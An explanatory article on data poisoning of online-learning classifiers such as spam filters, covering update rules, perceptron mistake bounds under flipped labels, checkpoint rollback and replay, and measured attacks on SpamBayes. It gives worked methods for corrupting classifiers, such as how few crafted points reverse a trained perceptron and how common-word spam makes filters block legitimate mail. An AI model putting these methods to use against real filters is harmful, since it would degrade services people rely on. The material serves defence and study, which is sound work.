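# Data poisoning of online-learning classifiers, and recovery by rolling back to earlier checkpoints

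## Online classifiers, poisoned examples and saved versions

An online-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes and keeps adjusting itself while people use it, one labelled example or small batch at a time. For example, a large email service's spam filter separates spam from legitimate mail and learns from users, who press a button to correct its mistakes. Because strangers supply these corrections, they can also damage the filter. Data poisoning means supplying training examples chosen to make the model worse, or to make it err in a way the attacker has picked. The main remedy is to save copies of the model, go back to one that worked, and retrain it on examples that someone has checked.

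### A filter that learns from its users

Google (2007) told Gmail users how it uses their "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" clicks. Each click adds to a record of which senders that user has flagged, and this record can overrule the system-wide filter. Gmail also combines reports from all users, and once many people have marked a message as spam, it soon blocks similar ones. Google says on its help page *Report spam in Gmail* that the more spam people report, the more efficiently Gmail identifies similar mail. Spammers keep rewriting their messages to get past filters, so a filter trained only once would fall behind.

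Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009), in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, explain that giving each user a separate filter, which nobody else could train, fails at a service like Yahoo! Mail because most people label very few messages and many label none. A filter that learned from one person's reports alone would be unreliable for nearly everyone, so the service has to pool reports. But anyone can open an account, so spammers can train the shared filter to let spam through. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, named one form of this "vote gaming", in which spammers' bots take over large numbers of mail accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Bursztein (2018), writing from Google in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try this on Gmail.

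Many wrong labels come from honest users, though. Attenberg and colleagues note that users disagree about what counts as spam, especially for business mail and newsletters. This makes an attacker's false reports harder to filter out, because a filter that discarded every contradictory report would lose much of what it needs to learn from.

### Four update rules

Write an example as a pair $(x, y)$. The vector $x$ lists the features of the input, for instance which words a message contains, and the label $y$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, put the whole family of online learners into one line:

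$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, z_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model at step $t$, $z_t = (x_t, y_t)$ is the example that just arrived, and $f$ is the update rule. The learner does not revisit earlier examples, so their effects, good or bad, persist only in $\theta_t$.

The perceptron is a linear classifier. It holds one weight per feature in a vector $w$, computes the score $w^\top x$, and predicts spam if the score is positive. It changes its weights only when its prediction disagrees with the given label, that is, when $y_t\, w_t^\top x_t \le 0$ (a score of exactly zero counts as a disagreement). Then

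$$w_{t+1} = w_t + y_t x_t.$$

So it adds the example if the label is spam, subtracts it if the label is legitimate, and otherwise does nothing.

Suppose a toy spam filter uses two words, "free" and "meeting", with weights $(1, -1)$. A message containing only "free" is $x = (1, 0)$ and scores 1, so the filter correctly classifies it as spam. An attacker reports it as legitimate. The perceptron subtracts the example and the weights become $(0, -1)$, so after one false report "free" no longer affects the score. A second report makes the weights $(-1, -1)$, and "free" now makes a message more likely to be classified as legitimate. A third identical report changes nothing, because the filter already classifies the message as legitimate. A false label therefore changes the weights when the perceptron currently classifies the example correctly.

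Logistic regression uses the same score but turns it into a probability of spam, $1/(1 + e^{-w^\top x})$. Its loss on an example, $\ell = \log(1 + e^{-y w^\top x})$, is small when the model gave the label a high probability. To train it online, the usual method is online gradient descent: after each example, take a step against the slope of the loss. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, write this as

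$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\big(\nabla \ell(w_t,(x_t,y_t)) + \nabla\Omega(w_t)\big),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the step size, which typically shrinks over time) and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. Leave out the penalty, work out the slope, and the rule becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_t\,\frac{y_t x_t}{1 + e^{\,y_t w_t^\top x_t}}.$$

This is the perceptron's step multiplied by the learning rate and by the probability the model gave to the opposite label. Every example moves the weights at least a little, and a false label moves a confident model by nearly a full step. In the toy filter, with a learning rate of 1, three false reports lower the weight on "free" from 1 to 0.27, then to −0.30, then to −0.72. More reports would lower it further, by smaller and smaller amounts. The filter of Attenberg and colleagues learned in much the same way, but with a squared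 loss instead of the logarithmic one.

The other two classifiers keep running statistics. Harris (2020), in *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, picked both of them, along with the perceptron, because one new example is enough to update them cheaply. Naive Bayes stores $N_c$, the number of examples it has seen in class $c$, and $N_{c,j}$, the number of those that contained feature $j$. A new example raises the counts for its labelled class:

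$$N_y \leftarrow N_y + 1, \qquad N_{y,j} \leftarrow N_{y,j} + 1 \ \text{ for each feature } j \text{ present in } x.$$

To classify an input, a simple version picks the class with the largest value of

$$N_c \prod_{j \in x} \frac{N_{c,j} + 1}{N_c + 2}.$$

This applies Bayes' rule under the "naive" assumption that features occur independently within a class. The added 1 and 2 stop a single unseen word from making the product zero. If the filter has 1,000 legitimate messages and ten contain "free", then ten more messages containing the word, falsely reported as legitimate, roughly double its apparent rate in legitimate mail, from about 1% to about 2%. SpamBayes, a popular filter that researchers later poisoned, also works from word counts.

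A nearest-centroid classifier stores the average point $\mu_c$ of each class and the number $n_c$ of examples behind it. It assigns an input to the class whose average is closest. Learning means updating a running average:

$$n_y \leftarrow n_y + 1, \qquad \mu_y \leftarrow \mu_y + \frac{x - \mu_y}{n_y}.$$

Each new example moves only the centroid of its labelled class. The hundredth example in a class moves that centroid by a hundredth of the distance between the two, so an attacker can still move it ten units by submitting a point a thousand units away.

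Removing an example's effect is much easier for some of these models than for others. Naive Bayes and nearest centroid produce the same model whatever order the examples arrive in, so an operator who still has the bad example can remove its effect on the model by subtracting it from the counts or the average. With the perceptron and logistic regression, each update depends on the weights left by earlier examples. Wang and Chaudhuri point out that changing one example in the stream influences every later version of the model, so subtracting the bad example's own update does not produce the model that would have existed without it. Even with naive Bayes and nearest centroid, a bad example can affect the later training data in ways that subtracting it does not undo, because users mostly report mistakes and a corrupted filter changes which reports arrive next.

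### What an attacker controls, knows and wants

A person who can only press "not spam" on other people's messages controls only the labels. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, call this a label-flip attack. A spammer who writes the message and also reports it from a second account controls the whole example. In other cases the attacker supplies the input and someone else labels it, as when a company's analysts or an automated tool label suspicious files. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, count such independent labelling as a defence. An attacker can still attempt a clean-label attack, which uses inputs that mislead the learner while carrying labels no reviewer would dispute.

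The number and timing of poisoned examples also matter. Wang and Chaudhuri let their attacker alter at most $K$ examples, anywhere in the stream. They also assume that the learner confines every input to a bounded range; without that limit, one very large example could change a linear model almost arbitrarily. Wang and colleagues add a weaker attacker who can insert examples only at fixed positions, as when a learner uses a bad source at certain times. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, classify attacks by their frequency, the maximum size of each one, and whether they shift the average of the data or only add noise around it.

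NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers by their knowledge, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about the system beyond what they can learn by querying it, to white-box attackers, who know the training data and the model in full. In online learning, it also matters whether the attacker knows which examples are coming. Wang and Chaudhuri assume that the attacker has the entire stream in advance, in order, plus the algorithm and any defence. A real spammer couldn't see future emails, but they defend the assumption by arguing that secrecy is poor protection and that attackers can often reverse-engineer a system. The assumption seems right for testing a defence, but much less useful for estimating how much harm a real attacker would do. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work knows the update rule, the past examples and the current model, but neither the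 coming examples nor the distribution that generates them. To compensate, it observes the effect of each poisoned example before choosing the next. Even this attacker can see the model's internals, which an email company would normally keep secret.

An indiscriminate attack tries to lower a filter's accuracy in general, so that people stop trusting it or switch it off. A targeted attack tries to change the answer on particular inputs and leave the rest alone. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, treat the two as ends of a spectrum and give the example of a spammer who wants to get the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" past a filter. The spammer first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that ignores word order cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns the harmless version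 as legitimate, it may later let the advertisement through. An attacker can also use this method to block a message that somebody wants to receive.

Terminology varies between authors. NIST uses "availability" poisoning for what Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate poisoning. Barreno and colleagues use "availability attack" for an attack that gets legitimate inputs blocked, and such an attack may be targeted. Cinà and colleagues also treat backdoor attacks as a separate category, in which the poisoned model misclassifies any input containing a pattern that the attacker adds.

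Wang and Chaudhuri also distinguish between a "semi-online" attacker, who cares only about the model at the end of training, and a "fully-online" attacker, who wants to do as much harm as possible over the whole run. The distinction matters for a mail filter in daily use because restoring a good model stops the harm from growing but does not recover mail that was already lost.

### Saved versions and the times to use them

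A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one moment. For these four classifiers it is small, containing a weight for each feature, or a count or average for each feature and class, plus a few totals. To choose between checkpoints, an operator needs a held-out set, which is a set of labelled examples kept out of training and used only to measure accuracy. Bursztein recommends a "golden" set of known attacks and normal content that a new classifier must classify correctly before it goes into production. If the operator adds users' reports to the held-out set without checking them, an attacker can corrupt the accuracy measurement as well as the model.

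Suppose an operator saves a checkpoint on Monday, poisoning begins on Wednesday, and someone notices on Friday. Rollback means restoring Monday's checkpoint. Harris counts the ability to revert to an earlier version as a safeguard for applications whose shared model gets corrupted. Rollback is quick, but it discards everything the filter learned from honest users since Monday. Replay tries to save that work by starting from Monday's checkpoint and rerunning the later updates without the suspect ones. The operator must have stored the examples in order and have some way of telling which are suspect. A fork is a separate line of training that starts from the old checkpoint, possibly while the damaged model stays in service. If the model is public, outsiders could start a fork too. *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris and Waggoner, 2019) proposed hosting such a model on a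 blockchain.

Whichever route the operator takes, the restored model needs training data, and the attacker could poison the model again if that data came from the same open stream of reports. The operator therefore needs vetted data, meaning training examples that somebody has checked by a means the attacker does not control. For example, staff might label a sample of messages themselves. A vote among user accounts would not qualify if the attacker owns many of the accounts.

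An operator has three chances to act against poisoning, and rollback is the last. The first comes before the model learns from an example, when the operator can limit how many reports each account contributes, as Bursztein advises, or reject examples that look out of place, as in the defences Wang and colleagues study.

Poisoning can also be detected while the filter runs, by monitoring its accuracy. NIST says that this usually exposes indiscriminate poisoning, because accuracy drops sharply, but that catching an attack so late may be less desirable than preventing it. A targeted attack is harder to detect. If it changes the answer on one message in a held-out set of 10,000, measured accuracy falls by a hundredth of a percentage point, and if the set contains no affected message, accuracy does not fall at all. A conventional classifier can also be tested between training and release, but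 online learning removes that pause. *Online AutoML* (2026), a paper on networks of connected devices, repeats an earlier survey's warning that systems fed by live streams are especially exposed because they lack offline validation.

Accuracy can also fall without an attack. Legitimate inputs and their correct labels change over time, which is called drift, and a filter that has adapted to new kinds of mail may do worse on an old held-out set. Hu and Duan argue that frequent poisoning that shifts the data can become statistically indistinguishable from legitimate change. An operator who mistakes drift for poisoning and rolls back will restore an outdated model.

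The remaining chance comes after someone has found the damage. The operator then has to work out when it started. In the example above, a checkpoint from Thursday might still score well on the held-out set, particularly if the attack was targeted, but restoring it would also restore a day of poisoned updates.

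## The perceptron under wrong labels, and the first rules for keeping an earlier classifier (1958 to 2007)

Researchers had a reason to keep earlier versions of a classifier long before they studied poisoning, because a perceptron's latest update can make it worse if some labels are wrong. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958. By 1962 H. D. Block and Albert Novikoff had proved that it makes only a limited number of mistakes when a linear classifier can separate the classes. Later authors extended the bound to streams with wrong labels. But a perceptron that makes few mistakes over a long stream can still be useless at the moment someone saves it.

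### Novikoff's bound

The theorem is usually named after Novikoff, who wrote *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* for the US Office of Naval Research. Mohri and Rostamizadeh's proof in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* also works, with one change, when some labels are wrong.

Suppose every input has length at most $r$, so $\|x_t\| \le r$, and some vector $v$ of length 1 separates the two classes with margin $\rho > 0$, so $y_t\, v^\top x_t \ge \rho$ for every example. The perceptron starts with all weights at zero and adds $y_t x_t$ to them whenever its prediction disagrees with the label. Let $M$ be the number of updates and $w$ the weights after the last one. The proof compares two estimates of the length of $w$.

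The lower estimate comes from the direction $v$. Each update raises $v^\top w$ by $y_t\, v^\top x_t$, which is at least $\rho$, so after $M$ updates $v^\top w \ge M\rho$. Since $v$ has length 1, the vector $w$ must be at least that long:

$$\|w\| \ge v^\top w \ge M\rho.$$

For the upper estimate, expand the squared length after one update:

$$\|w_t + y_t x_t\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + 2\,y_t\, w_t^\top x_t + \|x_t\|^2.$$

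The perceptron updates only when $y_t\, w_t^\top x_t \le 0$, so the middle term never adds anything, and the squared length grows by at most $r^2$. After $M$ updates, $\|w\| \le r\sqrt{M}$. Put the two together:

$$M\rho \le \|w\| \le r\sqrt{M}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \left(\frac{r}{\rho}\right)^2.$$

If $r/\rho = 10$, the perceptron makes at most 100 updates, regardless of the length of the stream or the number of features. The proof assumes nothing about where the examples come from, so the bound applies even if an enemy chooses every input and the order in which they arrive, as long as the labels are right and the margin holds.

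### The same bound with wrong labels

With wrong labels there may be no vector that separates the classes, so the bound needs a measure of how badly the best one fails. The usual measure is the hinge loss. For a vector $u$ of length at most 1 it is

$$\ell_t = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{y_t\, u^\top x_t}{\rho}\right).$$

The loss is zero if $u$ puts the example on the side its label demands, with a margin of at least $\rho$, and it grows steadily as the example moves the other way. Let $L$ be the sum of these losses over the examples that trigger an update. Mohri and Rostamizadeh show that

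$$M \le \left(\frac{r}{\rho} + \sqrt{L}\right)^2,$$

and since this holds for every $u$ and $\rho$, one may use whichever pair gives the smallest number.

Only the lower estimate changes in the proof. An update now raises $u^\top w$ by at least $\rho(1 - \ell_t)$, so after $M$ updates $u^\top w \ge \rho(M - L)$. The upper estimate still holds, because it never asked whether the label was true. Therefore $\rho(M - L) \le r\sqrt{M}$, which is a quadratic inequality in $\sqrt{M}$. Its solution is

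$$\sqrt{M} \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r}{\rho} + \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{\rho^2} + 4L}\right) \le \frac{r}{\rho} + \sqrt{L}.$$

Now let someone flip labels in a stream that $u$ would otherwise separate with margin $\rho$. With its true label an example has $y_t\, u^\top x_t$ between $\rho$ and $r$. Flipping the label reverses the sign, so the loss on that example jumps from zero to somewhere between 2 and $1 + r/\rho$. When $r/\rho = 10$, each flip adds at most 11 to $L$, ten flips add at most 110, and the bound rises from 100 updates to $(10 + \sqrt{110})^2$, or about 420. (The middle expression above, before the last simplification, gives 276.)

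*Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) gives an older bound that is much looser here. It sums the squared losses, which suits data with many small violations, but a flipped label is a large one. For the same ten flips, the bound allows about 2,000 updates.

In a stream of a million examples, 420 disagreements come to 0.04%. At most ten of them are on false labels. The others are on correctly labeled examples that the perceptron got wrong, either while it was first learning or because of damage from the false labels. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the share of flipped labels grows. If an attacker flips 1% of the million labels, the bound allows about 117,000 mistakes, or 12% of the stream. At 10%, the bound exceeds the length of the stream, so it guarantees nothing.

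### How few points cancel a trained perceptron

Both bounds count mistakes over the whole stream and don't show how good the last classifier is. All ten flips could come at the very end, and Wang and Chaudhuri's "semi-online" attacker, who cares only about the final model, would put them there.

The upper estimate on $\|w\|$ shows how little such an attacker needs. After training on clean labels, $M \le (r/\rho)^2$, so

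$$\|w\| \le r\sqrt{M} \le \frac{r^2}{\rho}.$$

The attacker submits a point of length $r$ that lies in the same direction as $w$, and labels it negative. The perceptron subtracts the point, which shortens $w$ by $r$. About $r/\rho$ of these points reduce $w$ to roughly zero. At most one more reverses its direction, and the perceptron then misclassifies everything it used to get right. For $r/\rho = 10$, eleven points are always enough.

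The number of earlier clean examples makes no difference once the perceptron classifies them correctly, because it then stops changing and the length of $w$ stays the same. By contrast, in naive Bayes and nearest centroid each clean example adds to a count, which dilutes the effect of later examples.

A perceptron with weights $(3, 1)$ gives the point $(1, 1)$ a score of 4 and correctly classifies it as positive. An attacker then sends the point $(2, 1)$ with a negative label. Its score is 7, which is positive, so the perceptron subtracts the point from its weights, leaving $(1, 0)$. A second copy scores 2, which is still positive, so the perceptron subtracts it again and the weights become $(-1, -1)$. Now $(1, 1)$ scores $-2$, and the perceptron misclassifies it. The attack worked even though $(2, 1)$ points about eight degrees away from $(3, 1)$, so the attacker didn't need to know the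 weights exactly.

Correctly labeled examples can repair some of this damage. If $(1, 1)$ arrives twice with its correct label, the weights go to $(0, 0)$ and then to $(1, 1)$, and the perceptron classifies that point correctly again. But the old weights $(3, 1)$ put the point $(1, -2)$ in the positive class, and the new weights $(1, 1)$ put it in the negative class. An operator who had saved $(3, 1)$ could restore both classifications at once by reloading those weights.

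The cancellation argument depends on a few assumptions:

- The perceptron has no bias term, which is a constant added to every score. A common way to include one is as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. An attacker can't change that feature, so it may be impossible to aim a point exactly along $w$, and the attack may take more points or leave some answers intact.
- Every update adds or subtracts the full example. Any other constant step gives the same count if training started from zero, because it scales the clean updates and the poisoned ones alike. A step size that shrinks over time does weaken late poison, but it also slows the response to drift.
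- The attacker chooses the inputs freely, up to length $r$. Someone who writes emails can include words with large positive weights but can't include a negative number of words, and someone who controls only labels has to wait for a suitable message.

### Rules for keeping an earlier classifier

The perceptron produces a new classifier at every update, and when some labels in the stream are wrong, the newest classifier is not necessarily the best. Harris later observed this instability in simulations of shared models. Between 1986 and 2004, researchers proposed several ways to use the earlier classifiers.

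Stephen Gallant's method requires the least computation. The learner counts how many examples in a row its current weights have classified correctly, and it keeps the weights with the longest run so far "in its pocket". Whenever the current weights beat that record, they replace the pocket weights. When training ends, the learner uses the pocket weights. Gallant suggested this in 1986, and in *Perceptron-based learning algorithms* (Gallant, 1990) he described it as making perceptron learning well behaved even on noisy and contradictory data. Other authors call it the "longest survivor" rule.

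Weights can classify a long run of examples correctly by luck, so Gallant also proposed a "ratchet" version, which evaluates candidates on the entire training set and keeps the best. *On convergence properties of pocket algorithm* proves that this version reaches optimal weights in a finite number of steps, whatever the training set. These weights are optimal for the training set as given, so any false labels in it influence which weights are kept.

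Littlestone (1989), in *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, separated training from choosing a classifier. The learner runs through its training examples and saves every classifier it uses along the way. It then tests all of them and keeps the one that does best. Freund and Schapire describe the test examples as a separate set, so the method is a direct forerunner of choosing a checkpoint by held-out accuracy.

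Setting examples aside for testing leaves fewer for training. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, found a way to test each classifier on the training stream itself. The trick is to judge a classifier only by examples that arrived after it was formed, since those had no part in shaping it. Let $h_i$ be the classifier in use when example $i$ arrives, in a stream of $T$ examples. Its score is

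$$\frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{t=i}^{T} \ell\big(h_i(x_t), y_t\big) \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(T(T+1)/\delta\big)}{2(T-i+1)}},$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure one is willing to accept. The learner keeps the classifier with the lowest score. The first term is the error rate on the rest of the stream. The second is a penalty for having had a short test.

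Suppose $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. A classifier tested on the last 100 examples has a penalty of 0.33, and one tested on the last 5,000 has a penalty of 0.046. So a late classifier that made no errors on its 100 examples ranks below an earlier one that misclassified 5% of its 5,000.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the chosen classifier's error rate on new examples is at most

$$\frac{M}{T} + 6\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{2(T+1)}{\delta}}.$$

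This uses Novikoff's count to bound the error rate of one particular classifier, which the count alone could not do. The bound is loose for short streams. With 100 mistakes in 10,000 examples, the upper bound on the error rate is 23%; with 100 mistakes in a million, it is 2.5%. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile later tightened the result in *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms*.

Freund and Schapire's voted perceptron keeps every weight vector instead of selecting one, and records how many examples each vector stayed in use for. It labels a new input by a vote of all the vectors, weighted by those counts. A variant averages the scores instead of counting votes, which for a linear classifier is equivalent to using one averaged weight vector.

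Freund and Schapire tested this on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 more for testing. After one pass through the training images, linear perceptrons that used their last weights got 14.7% of the test images wrong. Voting cut this to 8.5% and averaging to 8.7%. Nobody had tampered with the labels, but the digits aren't linearly separable, so the perceptron kept changing its weights, and the last set depended on its most recent mistakes. After ten passes the gap was still 13.5% against 8.1%. When Freund and Schapire expanded the features so that a perceptron could separate the digits, the methods ended up with nearly equal error rates.

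### The rules under random label noise

Khardon and Wachman (2007), in *Noise Tolerant Variants of the Perceptron Algorithm*, compared the last classifier, the longest survivor and the voted perceptron on 150 artificial data sets of 600 examples each. They varied the number of features and the margin, and flipped 0, 5, 10, 15 or 25% of the labels at random. They also used ten real data sets of 198 to 70,000 examples. For most of them they ran 100 passes over the training data and measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the remaining tenth, and repeats until each tenth has been used for testing.

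They also included the perceptron with margin, which updates on mistakes and on correct answers whose score falls below a threshold $\tau$. Physicists had proposed it in 1987 to separate the classes more widely, without considering noise.

With clean labels, the last classifier, the longest survivor and voting tied on all 30 artificial sets. When Khardon and Wachman flipped a quarter of the labels, voting beat the last classifier on 16 of the 30 sets and lost on four. The longest survivor beat the last classifier on 13 and lost on seven. Over all 150 sets, voting beat the last classifier on 59 and lost on 12.

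The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on their artificial sets with 50 features and the smallest margin.

| Labels flipped | Last classifier | Longest survivor | Voted | Last classifier, trained with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 97.0 |
| 5% | 81.7 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| 10% | 77.8 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 84.6 |
| 15% | 71.2 | 72.9 | 75.6 | 81.6 |
| 25% | 59.9 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 70.7 |

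The random flips also affected the test examples, so even a perfect classifier would score only about 75% in the bottom row. The scores in the last column are somewhat optimistic because they use the best threshold in hindsight. When Khardon and Wachman selected the threshold from the training data alone, the score for 5% noise fell from 89.4 to 87.7, about the same as voting.

On real data, the last classifier's accuracy depended heavily on luck. On the Adult data set, with 20,000 training examples and no added noise, it averaged 76.5% accuracy with a standard deviation of 11.1 points. Always guessing the more common class scores 75.9%. The longest-surviving classifier averaged 82.3% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and voting averaged 84.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5. An operator who saved the Adult model at an arbitrary moment could have got a decent classifier or a very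 bad one.

The longest-surviving classifier was less dependable on other data. On the largest set of digits it reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the last classifier and 88.0% for voting. Khardon and Wachman called this a failure of the simple rule and suggested evaluating the ratchet version and the penalised rule, which they had not run.

The perceptron with margin did better than they expected, and they knew of no theory to explain it. The earlier arithmetic suggests at least one advantage against poison. If training with threshold $\tau$ runs until it needs no more updates, every clean training example has a score of at least $\tau$ on the correct side. A poisoned update can change that score by at most $r^2$, so the attacker needs at least $\tau/r^2$ updates before the classifier gets any of those examples wrong. An ordinary perceptron may get one wrong after a single update.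 The threshold can't be raised without limit, since very large values reduced accuracy in the experiments.

### Why a poisoner breaks the guarantees

Khardon and Wachman flipped labels at random, and the theory behind the selection rules makes a similar assumption, that all examples, past and future, are drawn independently from one distribution. A classifier's past results are then a fair sample of its future ones. A classifier that errs on 1% of inputs has only about one chance in 23,000 of classifying 1,000 examples without a mistake, so a run that long is strong evidence that a classifier is accurate. Freund and Schapire's guarantee for voting relies on the same assumption. New examples come from the same distribution as the training stream, so the expected rate of mistakes during training limits the expected rate on new inputs.

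An attacker can falsify the record that these rules use to judge a classifier. In the earlier example, two copies of $(2, 1)$ drove the perceptron from $(3, 1)$ to $(-1, -1)$. If the attacker sends another thousand copies, still labelled negative, the ruined classifier also labels them all negative, so it never changes and its run reaches a thousand. The pocket rule then keeps the ruined weights unless the old ones had a longer run, and the voted perceptron gives the ruined weights a thousand votes. The penalised rule does no better, because it tests $(3, 1)$ on the same thousand false labels and counts an error each time. An operator could discard exact duplicates, but the attacker could vary the point slightly.

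The mistake bounds hold for any sequence of examples, including one that an attacker wrote. Only the inference from few past mistakes to few future ones requires independent examples, and an operator needs that inference to choose a saved version.

Littlestone's rule is the easiest to adapt to poisoned training data. His analysis also assumed independent examples, but the rule tests classifiers on examples that were not used for training. If the operator has vetted the test examples and they resemble the mail that will arrive next, the comparison between saved classifiers is fair no matter who influenced the training stream. The comparison is still subject to sampling error, and at least one saved classifier has to be good.

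An attacker who can react to the learner's predictions is worse still. In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz measure a learner by its regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed classifier in some collection. They recall an observation by Thomas Cover from 1965. Suppose the collection holds just two classifiers, one that always answers "spam" and one that always answers "legitimate", and the attacker labels each message with the opposite of the learner's prediction. Any learning algorithm will then be wrong every time, but one of the two classifiers will be right at least half the time, so the regret will be at least half the number of messages.

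Label errors are much easier to tolerate if they are random. Ben-David and colleagues show that if each label is wrong with probability at most 25%, and the learner chooses from a finite set of rules that includes the true one, a suitable algorithm's error rate against the true labels falls towards zero, so it becomes more accurate than the labels it learns from. Experiments with random flips can therefore make a method look much safer than it would be against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

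### A perceptron that tolerates chosen false labels

Ten years after Khardon and Wachman's comparison, Yan and Zhang (2017), in *Revisiting Perceptron*, proved a guarantee for a modified perceptron whose labels an adversary may corrupt. The learner draws unlabelled inputs and asks for labels only when an input falls in a narrow band near its current decision boundary. If the label disagrees, it updates by

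$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 2\,(w_t^\top x_t)\,x_t.$$

The inputs and weight vectors all have length 1, and this update preserves the length of $w$, so it only rotates the boundary. It moves $w$ by $2|w_t^\top x_t|$, which is small inside the band, so no single false label can turn the classifier far. A false label does the most damage to an ordinary perceptron when the point lies directly along $w$, but that point is far outside the band, and the learner never requests its label.

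Yan and Zhang show that the learner reaches an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ with high probability if the fraction of false labels is no more than a constant times

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\ln d + \ln\ln(1/\epsilon)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. For a target error of 1% with 1,000 features this comes to about 0.12%, times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. If the flips are instead random, with a probability below one half for every input, the algorithm can reach any target error, though it needs more labels as the probability approaches one half.

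The proof covers false labels but not inputs chosen by an adversary. It assumes that inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from the surface of a sphere, and Yan and Zhang say in a footnote that their setting differs from online learning in which an adversary may choose each example. Some assumption about the distribution of inputs seems unavoidable. Earlier work they cite shows, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that for some distributions no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, even when some linear classifier is almost always right. In spam filtering, the proof therefore doesn't cover a spammer who writes a message and reports it from a second account.

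## Poisoned spam filters and testing each example before learning from it (2004 to 2012)

In the mid-2000s, people who wrote and sold spam filters disagreed about whether a spammer could poison one. Many of the filters were related to naive Bayes, so they called the supposed attack "Bayesian poisoning". Between 2008 and 2012, researchers replaced most of this argument with measurements. They found that counts and averages tolerate a good deal of random error, but an attacker who chooses the examples can do serious damage with few messages. They also tested a defence that checks the effect of each example before the filter learns from it.

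### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the published evidence and noted that vendors' opinions depended on what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that it had little effect. Paul Graham, who had done much to popularise Bayesian filtering, had argued in 2002 that a spammer would need words unusually common in one person's legitimate mail, such as friends' names, and had no way to find them out.

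Most of the tests added innocent words to a spam message to get that message past the filter, so much of this evidence wasn't about data poisoning, which corrupts what a filter learns. In Graham-Cumming's own 2004 test, adding random words got only 0.04% of the altered spam delivered. Greg Wittel and Felix Wu got spam past SpamBayes by adding 50 common English words, but critics pointed out that their test messages had very little header information, which most filters rely on heavily.

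Graham-Cumming then tried attacking the filter's training. If an attacker sends a flood of spam messages that each contain a single made-up word, such as "HLAHEJGE", the filter's total number of spam messages rises but its count for each real spam word does not, so those words look rarer in spam than they are. He ran 10,075 of his own messages through a filter that trained on every message, using its own classification as the label. When he added 100 one-word messages for each real spam message, 341,700 in all, the share of real spam that the filter caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. The attack took about 3,400 messages for each spam message delivered. An operator could stop it by deleting rare words from the database. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

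That was a fair verdict on attacks meant to get spam delivered, but one experiment in his review tested an attack that blocks legitimate mail. In 2004 Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd added common English words to the spam that a filter trained on. The filter then associated those words with spam and began to flag legitimate mail. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. An attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked can therefore use ordinary words, without knowing anyone's private vocabulary.

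### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, where 0 points to legitimate mail and 1 to spam. Let $N_S$ and $N_L$ be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and let $N_S(w)$ and $N_L(w)$ be the numbers of each that contain the word $w$. The raw score is

$$P(w) = \frac{N_L\,N_S(w)}{N_L\,N_S(w) + N_S\,N_L(w)}.$$

This is the word's rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and in legitimate mail. Only the presence of a word in a message counts, so repeating it has no effect.

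Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages. A word that occurs in 100 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages scores $5/105$, or 0.05. Now an attacker sends 101 spam messages that contain the word, and the filter learns them as spam. The word has now occurred in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score is

$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 106}{5{,}000 \times 106 + 5{,}101 \times 100} = 0.51.$$

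A rarer word, one that had occurred in 10 legitimate messages and no spam, goes from 0 to 0.91.

The table compares this attack with 100 random mistakes, in which users mislabel 1% of the messages in each class. The middle column uses the average counts such mistakes would produce.

| Messages containing the word | Score before | After 100 random label errors | After 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|---|
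| 2,000 legitimate, 1,000 spam | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 100 legitimate, 5 spam | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 10 legitimate, 0 spam | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

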